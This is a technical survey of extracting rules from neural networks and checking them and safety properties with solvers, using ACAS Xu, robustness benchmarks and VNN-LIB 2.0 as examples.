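A list of paths can run to millions of entries, as it did for the Rejoin network, which is too long for anyone to read. People who want to know what a network does often work from a much shorter set of rules extracted from it. Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, distinguishes "black box" extraction, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs, from "white box" extraction, which analyses its weights. One common black-box method trains a decision tree to predict the network's outputs on many inputs. Each route from the root of the tree to a leaf becomes a rule with a premise (a condition on the input) and a class.

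### Three queries for a solver

Let rule i have premise pᵢ and class kᵢ. A solver can search for three kinds of fault.

| Query | What the solver looks for | What a solution means |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | An input that satisfies pᵢ but to which the network gives a class other than kᵢ | Rule i is false of the network |
| Overlap | An input that satisfies both pᵢ and pⱼ, where kᵢ and kⱼ differ | Rules i and j contradict each other |
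| Gap | An input in the domain that satisfies none of the premises | The rule set has nothing to say there |

The overlap and gap queries are the old checks for decision tables. Only the truth query involves the network, which usually makes it the slowest. If every rule passes the truth query, no two rules can contradict each other, because the network gives each input just one class. The overlap query is still useful as a quick first test, since any overlap proves that at least one of the two rules is false.

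Suppose someone extracts two rules from the two-sensor robot network, which has three ReLUs and six feasible paths:

- x₁ > 0.6 gives "stop"
- x₁ < 0.2 gives "go"

Both rules are true. Only three of the six paths contain inputs with x₁ > 0.6. Where h₁ and h₂ are both on, the margin of "stop" over "go" is 2x₁ − 1.2. Where only h₁ is on, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, and x₂ is at least x₁, so the margin is at least 2x₁ − 1.2. Where only h₂ is on, the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.2, and x₂ is at most 1 − x₁, which gives the same lower limit. That limit is positive whenever x₁ > 0.6, so the truth query has no solution. A similar calculation confirms the rule for "go".

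The two premises don't overlap, but they leave a gap. Neither rule applies when x₁ is between 0.2 and 0.6, which is 40% of the input square.

Adding a default rule, "otherwise go", closes the gap. A default applies whenever no other rule's premise holds, so a rule set with one always passes the gap check, whatever class the default names. The truth query is therefore needed to find errors in the default. Here it finds the input (0.5, 0.1), where "stop" scores 0.4 and "go" scores 0.2, so the default is wrong. It is wrong on 14.9% of the square in total, while "otherwise stop" would be wrong on 25.1%. Braking may be the safer mistake for a robot, but "otherwise stop" describes this network less accurately.

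Suppose the extraction also produces "x₂ at least 0.9 gives go". This contradicts the rule for x₁ > 0.6 on the 4% of the square where both premises hold. The overlap query finds the conflict but doesn't show which rule is wrong. The truth query shows that the new rule is false where x₂ is at least 0.9 and x₁ > 0.35, which is 6.5% of the square. More than a third of its errors therefore lie where neither of the original rules contradicts it.

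### Why boxes leave gaps

By 1994, researchers were proving that rules extracted from a neural network hold for that network. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, gives each unit a range of possible values and narrows these ranges by linear programming, working forwards and backwards through the layers. To test a rule, Thrun adds the assumption that its conclusion is false. If the ranges then contradict each other, no input can break the rule. Every rule the method confirms is true, but it can miss true rules because it analyses each layer separately, which leaves the ranges wider than necessary.

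Thrun applied this to a network that predicts the position of a robot arm with five joints. The arm stands on a table, and a configuration is safe if the tip stays above the tabletop. The procedure starts from a random configuration that no earlier rule covers, puts a small box around it, and enlarges the box as long as the proof succeeds. One of the resulting rules constrains only two joints and covers 17.1% of all configurations. Most rules cover far less, especially near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

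| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough to cover half the space, which doesn't fit these averages.)

Thrun concludes that no finite number of these rules will ever cover the whole space, because the boundary between the classes is highly non-linear. In fact, a straight boundary causes the same trouble if it slopes. For the two-sensor robot, three more true rules shrink the 40% gap:

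- x₁ < 0.6 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.6 gives "go"
- x₁ < 0.35 and x₂ at least 0.6 gives "go"
- x₁ > 0.35 and x₂ > 0.85 gives "stop"

This leaves two squares, with sides of 0.4 and 0.25, which together cover 22% of the domain. The tie line runs through each of them from corner to corner. If an analyst cuts each square into quarters, the line crosses two of the quarters diagonally and misses the other two, which can each have a true rule. Four more rules halve the gap to 11%, and another eight halve it again, but the gap never reaches zero however many rules the analyst adds.

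Rules with sloping conditions can describe this network exactly. It outputs "stop" if at least one of these conditions holds, and "go" otherwise (assuming ties go to "go"):

- x₁ > 0.6
- x₁ − x₂ > 0.2
- x₁ + x₂ > 1.2 and x₁ > 0.35

The default in this rule set passes the truth query, so "otherwise go" is harmless here. Any ReLU classifier has an exact finite description of this kind, built from its path conditions and margins. For a large network, though, the description may be about as long as the list of paths it was meant to replace. Thrun's network used smooth activations, so its boundary was curved, and even sloping conditions could only approximate it.

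### Rules from a flight controller

Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method*, proposed counting rule extraction as a formal method for verifying neural networks, since it restates the network's software in logic that people can examine. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Darrah, Taylor and Skias had already applied it to a network from a NASA flight-control project, which had flown on a modified F-15. The network keeps learning during flight to compensate for failures such as a broken actuator. It divides the input space into cells, each around a central point, and assigns every input to the nearest centre.

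Their algorithm writes one rule for each cell. The premise limits each input to the range between its smallest and largest values among the training points that fell into the cell. The conclusion is the cell's class or, for a network that outputs numbers, the range of each output. They first tested the algorithm on 150 iris flowers of three species, using each fifth of the data in turn as the test set. The rules matched the network on 82% of classifications.

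They then extracted rules from networks trained on F-15 simulator data and compared them with the project's requirements documents. The comparison could reveal, for example, a premise that went beyond an input's permitted range, which might mean the network was initialised badly. They suggested that the rules could also be examined with a model checker, a program that tests a logical description against requirements. They had not yet decided how to measure the accuracy of the flight rules, but planned to start by measuring how much of the domain the rules covered.

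The three printed flight rules don't overlap, but there are gaps between them. One applies up to Mach 0.7738 and the next begins at Mach 0.77404, so an aircraft flying at Mach 0.7739 matches none of them. There are similar gaps in altitude. A box drawn tightly around training points usually stops short of neighbouring boxes, and boxes can also overlap, because the cells aren't box-shaped. Elsarrar describes a second algorithm, whose rules always agree with this type of network but are hard for people to read.

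### Wurm's definitions

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard such checks are in general. The paper defines the questions precisely, including questions about a rule set as a whole, and works out their computational complexity. There had been earlier attempts to verify extracted rules, although Wurm reports knowing of none. Thrun had proved rules against a network three decades earlier, and Darrah and colleagues had compared rules with requirements. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) used extracted automata to check the robustness of networks that process sequences.

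The rules take several forms, which the two-sensor robot can illustrate with true examples.

| Type | Premise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Limits on single inputs, joined by "and", "or" and "not" | x₁ > 0.6 gives "stop" |
| Oblique | Limits on weighted sums of inputs | x₁ − x₂ > 0.2 gives "stop" |
| MofN | At least, exactly or at most r of t conditions hold | At least two of x₁ > 0.6, x₁ − x₂ > 0.2 and x₁ + x₂ > 1.2 gives "stop" |
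| Monotonicity | A class wins at one input, and another input is larger in some stated respect | If "stop" wins, it still wins when x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same |

In all but the monotonicity rules, the conclusion restricts the network's output at a single input, without referring to the input's value.

Wurm calls a rule set consistent if some network obeys all of its rules, even if the rules came from a different network. For example, "x₁ > 0.6 gives go" and "otherwise stop" form a consistent set that badly misdescribes the robot.

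A rule set is exhaustive if it permits at most one output for every input. Completeness in a decision table, by contrast, only requires at least one rule to apply to each input, even if that rule leaves several outputs possible. An exhaustive set can still contain contradictions, because rules that contradict each other permit no output, which satisfies "at most one". Wurm gives the example of "x ≤ 0 gives 0" and "x ≥ −1 gives 1", which are exhaustive but contradict each other between −1 and 0.

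A set made up only of monotonicity rules is always consistent, because a network that always gives the same output satisfies every rule in it. The set is never exhaustive, because it permits any constant output.

### How hard the checks are

Wurm proves that checking whether rules hold of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for every type in the table. A false rule therefore always has a short, easily checked disproof, but no algorithm can settle every case efficiently unless P = NP. The disproof gives one path, as the state of each ReLU, and lists which of the rule's conditions hold. Linear programming can quickly confirm that some input fits this description.

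To show that the problem is hard, Wurm turns a logical formula into a ReLU network whose output on the unit cube reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "inputs in the cube give an output below 1" therefore holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. The argument is correct, and because the rule's premise is a single box, the difficulty comes entirely from the network.

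The corresponding proof for Boolean networks, whose values are all 0 or 1, is less informative. Wurm puts the difficult formula into the premise of a propositional rule and gives the rule an impossible conclusion, so the rule holds only if nothing satisfies the premise. Because this works with any network, however simple, the proof shows only that complicated premises are hard to check.

Checking consistency is also co-NP-hard for rules with propositional premises. Wurm's proof uses one rule that requires an output of 0 throughout the unit cube and others that require 1 at every corner where a given formula is true, so the rules conflict only if such a corner exists. The proof is sound, but it gives only a lower bound on the difficulty. In the conclusion, Wurm describes the verification tasks in general as belonging to co-NP, yet the open questions include how hard it can be to check MofN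 rules for consistency.

The proof that exhaustiveness is hard has a mistake. It divides the region where every input lies between 0 and 2 into unit cubes, one for each true/false assignment to a given formula's variables. The rules require an output of 0 on every cube whose assignment makes the formula false. If the formula has no solution, the rules cover all the cubes, and Wurm treats the set as exhaustive. But the definition of exhaustiveness applies to all real inputs, and the rules don't constrain inputs outside the cubes, so the set is never exhaustive. Adding a rule that requires an output of 0 everywhere outside the cubes repairs the proof. The rules then leave some inputs unconstrained exactly when the formula has a solution, so the theorem still holds.

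These results depend on the form of the premises. If every premise is a single box, checking for overlaps is easy, because two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap on every input. Finding gaps is still hard when there are many inputs. A row such as "A is true and B is false" can become the box x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5, and a set of these boxes fills the cube exactly when the corresponding logical formula is a tautology.

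### When rules can fix only a constant function

Wurm proves that if a finite set of propositional, oblique and MofN rules is both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network with real-valued outputs, the network must compute a constant function.

Suppose there are k rules. Each input satisfies some combination of their premises, and there are at most 2ᵏ combinations. The conclusions mention only the output, so inputs that satisfy the same combination have the same permitted outputs. An exhaustive set of rules permits only one output for each input, so the network can have at most 2ᵏ different outputs. But a ReLU network is continuous, so if it had two different outputs, it would also have to produce the infinitely many values between them. Its output must therefore be the same for every input.

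Wurm proves it differently. The proof takes a non-constant network and finds a small box where the output slopes and each premise holds either everywhere or nowhere. A few extra ReLUs shift the inputs inside the box. The new network differs from the old one but produces only outputs that the old one produced in that box, so it satisfies the same rules. This proof works with minor repairs. It also covers slightly more cases, because it assumes only that no other ReLU function satisfies the rules. For instance, the rules "x < 0 gives 0" and "x > 0 gives 0" don't cover x = 0, but the output there must also be 0 because ReLU functions are continuous.

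The theorem does not rule out exhaustive rules for a classifier's answers. A class label can change from "go" to "stop" with nothing in between, so the proof step that relies on continuity fails. For example, the exact description of the two-sensor robot has four rules, counting the default, and is consistent and exhaustive for the class, even though the robot sometimes stops and sometimes goes. Wurm's version of a classifier reports every class that ties for the highest score, so its rule set would also need a rule for the tie line, which oblique conditions can express.

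The theorem also doesn't rule out finite descriptions of real-valued scores in other formats. The list of paths includes statements such as "if only h₁ is on, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1.2". A finite number of these statements determine the robot's margin for every input, because their conclusions can depend on the input.

Continuity also means that rules for real-valued outputs can be inconsistent even when their premises don't overlap. For example, the rules "x ≤ 0 gives 0" and "x > 0 gives 1" form a decision table with no overlaps or gaps, but no ReLU network satisfies both, because its output would have to jump at 0. If 0 and 1 are class labels, a classifier can satisfy both rules by always giving class 0 a score of 0, giving class 1 a score of ReLU(x), and resolving ties in favor of class 0.

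Wurm proves that a ReLU network satisfying all the rules exists if the premises have some space between them and each conclusion is possible. The network can output one permitted value across each premise and slope between them. If the second rule begins at x = 0.1 instead, 10·ReLU(x) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.1) satisfies both rules. The rules then leave a gap between x = 0 and x = 0.1, where the output rises from 0 to 1.

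### Agreement on samples

The truth query can be too slow for a large network, so most researchers measure fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity from functional equivalence, which requires the same answer for every input in the domain. Equivalence between two decision trees is easy to check by comparing their leaves, but deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is NP-hard.

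Measured fidelity depends on which inputs the researcher samples. The robot's two original rules with the default "otherwise go" agree with the network on 85.1% of the square, so a uniform random sample would soon expose the errors. But if all the test inputs had x₁ below 0.2 or above 0.6, fidelity would be 100%. The rules can also score 100% on a representative sample and still make rare errors. If they agree with the network on 3,000 independent inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is still about one input in 1,000, and a safety property can fail because of a single input.

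Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, extracted 14 rules from a network that classifies breast tumours and 31 from one that predicts diabetes. They list an "exact translation" of the network into logic among their contributions, but later explain that only the step from decision tree to rules is exact, while the tree approximates the network. They define fidelity but report accuracy instead. On the tumour data, the network classified 94% of test cases correctly and the full rule set 89%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 5% of cases and could disagree on as many as 17%, depending on how many mistakes they share.

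Alsowail and colleagues also found that some rules lowered accuracy. Deleting three of the 14 raised it to 92%, and a set of only four rules did equally well. They describe the harmful rules as conflict-prone, and found them by deleting rules singly and in groups and measuring accuracy again. The overlap query could check for the conflicts directly. A gap query would also be useful after the deletions, since removing a rule can leave the inputs it covered with no rule. The final program can only follow its rules, which Alsowail and colleagues call a structural guarantee, but that guarantee does not extend to the original network.

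Sampling can be a good way to find candidate rules for a solver to prove. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) records which units in an inner layer are on or off, or their values, and trains a decision tree to predict a property of the network's output from them. It keeps only the leaves on which every training example has the same outcome, so every rule has 100% precision on the training data. On test images, precision fell to 94.66% for a rule describing images that a network correctly recognises as a handwritten 2. It fell much further, to 36% and 67%, for two rules predicting whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, would classify a vehicle correctly.

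They then used Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to try to prove two of the digit rules. It proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. After 20 minutes on the rule for 2, it had excluded six of the nine other digits and timed out on the rest. The quick proof is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule's premise already implies that 5 scores higher than eight of the nine other digits. The premise concerns the network's last layer, which has one unit for each digit. It requires the unit for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets lower ceilings than that for every other digit except 9.

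These proofs also cover less than the rules do, because the solver checks only inputs whose pixels and inner values stay within the ranges found among the training images that satisfy the rule. If a proof fails, the tool narrows the region and tries again, if necessary until the region contains a single training image, for which the proof is certain to succeed. Calling a rule "proved" therefore means little unless the region is stated. And although the rules were trained to predict correct answers, the solver proves only that the network outputs 5, not that the image shows a 5, because it has no definition of what a 5 looks like.

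*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses proofs on a smaller scale, to explain single decisions. It looks for a set of input features that, when held fixed, keep the network's predicted class the same however the other features vary within a given distance. A verifier checks this, and also checks that every feature in the set is necessary. Each explanation is a proved rule, but applies only near one input.

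Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, compare neural networks with case-based models, in which each training case adds support for or against an action. In an electricity market bidding task, a network and a case-based model chose the same action for 95.9% of inputs. However, for one of the three actions, the network's scores correlated only weakly (0.112) with the support from past cases.

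They also give a condition that guarantees agreement at a given input. Suppose a simplified model's score for every action is within ε of the network's score. If the simplified model's top action leads by more than 2ε, the network must choose the same action, because its score for that action can be at most ε lower and its score for any other action at most ε higher. This condition held for 95.5% of inputs in the bidding task, 91.9% in a task about predicting income and 79.9% in one about credit-card defaults. But measuring ε at an input requires running the network there, which already reveals its choice. Proving agreement across a whole region would require an ε that holds throughout the region.

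A description can match a network closely and still be a poor guide to the right answer. In *Faithful to What?*, a 2025 study of models that imitate networks, a linear model had an agreement score of 0.92 with a network that predicts medical insurance costs, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did.

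## Writing the safety properties and checking them against each other

A safety property states what people have decided the network must do, so a disagreement between the two usually means that the network needs fixing, whereas a disagreement with an extracted rule means that the rule is wrong. But people also write properties that contradict each other, or that almost any network would satisfy. An analyst can catch many of these mistakes with little work before trying to prove anything.

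### From a requirement to a query

The standard example is ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its advice originally filled a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which researchers compressed into 45 neural networks that need less than 3 MB in total. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them.

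Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second

The outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds).

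Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its input region is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and it forbids "clear" from having the lowest score. To check it, a solver searches for an input in this region at which the score of "clear" is less than or equal to each of the other four. If no such input exists, the property holds. Katz and colleagues tested 42 networks and found no violation in any of them.

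Some properties require a particular advisory instead of forbidding one. Property 5 requires "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Any of the other four advisories would violate it, so the query joins these four cases with "or".

### Ten properties and what they cover

Property 7 applies to every input that its network accepts: distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second (with a minimum of 100 for the aircraft itself). Most of the other regions are tiny by comparison.

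| Property | Networks | Situation | Requirement | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Distant, slow intruder; fast aircraft | "Clear" scores at most 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 2 | 36 | Same as property 1 | "Clear" does not have the highest score | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 42 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | "Clear" does not win | 1 in 40 million |
| 4 | 42 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | "Clear" does not win | 0 |
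| 5 | 1 | Near intruder, approaching from the left | "Strong right" wins | 1 in 180 million |
| 6 | 1 | Intruder far away | "Clear" wins | 1 in 2,000 |
| 7 | 1 | Any | Neither strong turn wins | All |
| 8 | 1 | Intruder behind, on a similar heading | "Weak left" or "clear" wins | 1 in 920 |
| 9 | 1 | Slow intruder nearby | "Strong left" wins | 1 in 32 million |
| 10 | 1 | Intruder far away to the left | "Clear" wins | 1 in 29,000 |

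Property 4 has a share of zero because it fixes ψ at exactly 0, which gives its region no thickness. A proof of property 4 therefore does not cover an intruder whose heading differs by even a thousandth of a radian. Property 6, by contrast, extends slightly outside the box because it allows distances up to 62,000 feet.

On 40 of the 45 networks, the only properties are among the first four, and together they constrain about one part in 5,000 of the box. Even that is generous, because properties 1 and 2 don't restrict the advice. Any of the five advisories can win while "clear" scores below 1,500 and avoids last place. Only properties 3 and 4 limit what most of these networks may advise, and two of the 40 networks have neither. (These shares treat all inputs as equally likely, which they aren't in real flights.)

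The solver found violations of two properties, and Katz and colleagues responded to them differently. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks they checked it on, but they considered this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 failed at an input where the network's output differed from the original lookup table's, and they planned to retrain that network. The solver reported a violation in both cases, so people had to decide whether the property or the network was wrong.

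### Do the properties contradict each other?

Two properties of the same network contradict each other if some input lies in both of their regions and no set of scores would meet both requirements. An analyst can check this without examining the network.

As Katz and colleagues applied the properties, the only pairs that overlap on a shared network are property 1 with properties 2, 6 and 7. These pairs are compatible because all four properties hold if "clear" scores 0 and every turn scores 1.

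VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, a total of 186 checks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). This adds 15 checks that Katz and colleagues left out. For example, they did not apply property 3 to the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear" and at least 60 seconds remained until loss of vertical separation, presumably because "clear" can be good advice with that much time left.

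Property 7 also applies to one of those three networks. Where the regions overlap, property 3 forbids "clear" and property 7 forbids both strong turns, so the network must advise a weak turn. The two properties are compatible, but neither one states this requirement.

Checking pairs can miss a contradiction among three or more properties. For example, if a third property forbade both weak turns in the same region, any two of the three could hold together, but all three would rule out every advisory. An analyst should therefore look for groups of properties whose regions share an input and test each group's requirements together. If the regions are boxes, a group shares an input whenever every pair in it overlaps.

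Requirements that refer to earlier moments are much harder to check. In *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, Menghi, Balai and colleagues give the example of a car controller. One requirement sets the new speed to the previous speed plus the throttle value whenever the throttle is positive. Another requires the new speed to be below 160 if the previous speed was 160. The two conflict if the driver presses the throttle at 160. Menghi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide consistency for all tables of such requirements. Their tool found the inconsistent tables in a set of 160 tables, but it could not confirm within a two-hour limit that any table was consistent.

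The ACAS Xu properties avoid this difficulty because each concerns one input to one network. But in flight, each advisory determines which network gives the next one, so the compatibility check doesn't cover sequences of advisories, such as a left turn followed immediately by a right turn.

### Properties made from labelled examples

People who verify image classifiers usually start from labelled examples, because nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels. For an example x with label y, local robustness requires the classifier to assign class y to every input within distance ε of x. The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

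Suppose two images have different labels and are no more than 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so the two properties require different classes for it, and no classifier can satisfy both.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close images with different labels come to each other in four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine broad classes). The last column below gives half the smallest distance, and the properties do not contradict each other at any radius less than that.

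| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Closest pair with different labels | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The usual radii are all below the limit, though SVHN's is close to it. They have not grown much since. The largest radius for CIFAR-10 in the 2026 competition is 8/255, again about 0.031.

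Yang and colleagues got these figures after removing a few bad examples. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. Three images in Restricted ImageNet also appear twice with different labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The two copies in each pair are at distance zero, so properties built from the full datasets contradict each other at every radius. Searching for each image's nearest neighbour with a different label finds such conflicts without running any network.

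If every pair with different labels is at least 2r apart, some classifier satisfies all the properties at radius r. It simply gives each input the class of the nearest example. An input within r of an example labelled "cat" is at least r away from every example with another label, so "cat" is the nearest class or ties for nearest. (A tie can happen only if two examples are exactly 2r apart, in which case the input halfway between them gets just one of the two classes.)

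Ordinary training does not produce such a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the best network in Yang and colleagues' comparison kept the correct class under attack for 46% of test images. They reached 99.99% only by training a network on the test images too. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) also found that the limit is a poor guide to the best training radius. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the training radius was less than a fifth of the limit.

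### What robustness leaves out

Consistency is weak evidence that the labels are right. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after assigning labels at random. The closest pairs with different labels were then 0.231 apart in MNIST and 0.125 apart in CIFAR-10, still more than twice the usual radius. Someone could therefore turn random CIFAR-10 labels into robustness properties that don't contradict each other, because most of the images are far apart whatever they show.

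The properties cover only small neighbourhoods of the examples, so they also don't define what a cat looks like. A new photograph of a cat will almost always lie outside all of these neighbourhoods. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even in a well-separated dataset, an image can be closer to an image from another class than to any from its own, so separation doesn't determine the new photograph's class either.

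The properties can be too strict inside the neighbourhoods. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), covers counterexamples that a person would not call mistakes. In one, a verifier slightly altered a handwritten 0 until the network read it as a 6. The altered digit does look like a 6, so the researchers count this as a false positive.

Afzal and colleagues ran a leading verifier on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 to estimate how common this is. Nine other classifiers labeled the MNIST counterexamples, and 13 labeled those for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if about 30% of these classifiers gave it. One MNIST network's label was acceptable on 48 of 695 counterexamples. The researchers then checked the counterexamples by eye and raised the number to 79, or 11%. (They report 12.86%, which does not match their counts.) For one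 CIFAR-10 network, the same process gave 35 of 615, or 6%.

To fix this, they relaxed the property so that the network may give any label that the judges consider acceptable for the original image. On the MNIST network, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples. The number of images for which the verifier proved the property rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993, so most of the original failures were real and not caused by the overly strict property. The relaxed property also depends on the judges, which are neural networks that make errors too.

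### Comparing two inputs or two networks

Some properties avoid the need for correct labels by comparing two runs of a network. To define global robustness, Katz and colleagues put two copies of the network side by side, with inputs x and x′, and require that whenever the inputs differ by at most δ, each score differs by at most ε. Scores can change gradually even where the class changes, so a classifier with several classes can satisfy this version everywhere. It is hard to verify because the query covers the whole domain and involves twice as many ReLUs, or 600 for an ACAS Xu network. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

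Monotonicity rules also compare pairs of inputs. An example is the two-sensor robot's rule that "stop" must still win when the first reading, x₁, rises. To check it, the solver searches for two inputs with the same x₂, where "stop" wins at the first and "go" wins at the second, which has a higher x₁. VNN-COMP includes similar checks for networks that estimate the size of a database query's result. A monotonicity check can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer for either input, but a network that always gives the same output passes it.

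An engineer can also require that the outputs of two networks stay close, for instance those of a network before and after retraining. If the proof succeeds, any safety property that the old network satisfied with enough margin also holds for the new one. The old network's mistakes also carry over, within the permitted difference.

### Defining a concept with a second network

The input region for a safety property is especially hard to write down when the inputs are images from a car's camera. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, wanted to prove that a network from Audi never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not describe a right-hand bend in terms of pixels, so they trained a second, small network to detect one from the values of units near the end of the main network. The solver then looks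 for values of those units at which the small network detects a right-hand bend and the main network suggests steering far left.

Because the query starts near the end of the main network, the solver can ignore millions of pixels and most of the layers. It still needs limits on the units' values. Limits that cover every possible image would include images of pure noise, so Cheng and colleagues used the smallest and largest values recorded on training images from a stretch of German motorway. They sometimes also limited the differences between neighbouring units. A monitor in the car must then raise a warning whenever a value falls outside these limits, because the proof no longer applies.

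They used this method to prove that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, provided the assumptions hold. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, and suspected that the cause was a fault in the network itself. For some concepts, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network was little better than chance, probably because the main network had discarded that information before its last layers.

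The proof also doesn't cover any bend that the second network fails to recognise. If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the second network misses it, Cheng and colleagues give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ. This probability can be high even when the second network misses many of the bends. Suppose 4% of images show a right-hand bend and the second network misses half of them. Then γ is 2% and the guarantee has a probability of 98%, but the proof covers only half of the bends.

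Xie and colleagues generalised this idea in 2022, according to appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Their specification language lets a property refer to other networks by name. One example property requires a general classifier to recognise a traffic sign whenever a specialist classifier does. The solver has to handle all the networks at once, which limits the method to small ones. The two classifiers also satisfy the property if they both misread the same sign.

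Properties can also refer directly to activation patterns, as do the rules that Gopinath and colleagues extracted with Prophecy. An analyst can generate such properties automatically, but because they come from the network's own behaviour, they can include mistakes the network makes consistently. Retraining may also change what each unit responds to, so a property might not make sense for the next version of the network.

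### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Until 2026, the common format for verification queries could not directly express most of these ideas. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks in a query | One | Several, including copies of one network |
| Inputs and outputs | One array of each | Any number of arrays |
| Values inside the network | Unavailable | Available by name |
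| Type of number | Unstated | Declared for every input and output |
| Meaning of a query | No formal definition | Formal definition, checked with a proof assistant |

Under version 1.0, people who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into a single file. The file they verified was therefore not the one that would run, and the solver could not recognise that two parts of it were copies. In version 2.0, users can declare in a query that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but different constants, so the solver can reuse results from one when analysing the other. One VNN-COMP benchmark added connections that carried a network's inputs through to its outputs, because version 1.0 could not express a property relating the two.

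Under the new definition, a query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes every assertion true when the networks compute their outputs. A query can express that a bad input exists, but it still can't express, for example, that every input has a safe alternative nearby. The number types matter because many solvers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. A query must now explicitly allow exact reasoning by declaring its numbers as "real".

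Adoption was quick, with every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 provided in both versions. Two new sets of ACAS Xu queries, one on monotonicity and one on networks with the same structure, exist only in version 2.0.

### Testing the properties

In VNN-LIB, as in the ACAS Xu queries, a property holds when the solver finds no solution. A property with an empty input region therefore holds for every network, and logicians call it vacuous. For example, Property 3 requires ψ to be at least 3.10 radians. If an engineer wrote 177.6, the value in degrees, no input would qualify because ψ never exceeds π, and the solver would report a proof. To detect a vacuous property, the engineer can delete the condition on the outputs and run the query again. The solver should now return an input, and the engineer can check that it looks like the intended situation. If the property relies on a second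 network, such as a sign detector, the test has to include that network, because a detector that never detects a sign also makes the region empty.

Compatibility needs another check whenever someone adds a property or applies an old one to more networks, as VNN-COMP did with property 3.

A property can also be too weak to rule out bad behaviour. A good test is to run the whole set on an obviously unsafe network, which should fail. For example, VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 checks on text filters for chatbots. Each check requires the filter to answer "positive" throughout a region built from variations on one sentence, so a filter that answered "positive" to everything would pass them all.

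If a bad network passes unexpectedly, the verifier itself may be at fault. VNN-COMP tests verifiers on problems with known answers. One set encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks. Another contains counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding.

The ACAS Xu properties do badly on the unsafe-network test. A network that ignores its inputs and always advises a weak left turn satisfies properties 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 if it gives weak left a score of 0, "clear" a score of 1 and the other turns a score of 2. If this network replaced all 45 networks, it would pass 182 of VNN-COMP's 186 checks, and 42 of the 45 copies would have no violations.

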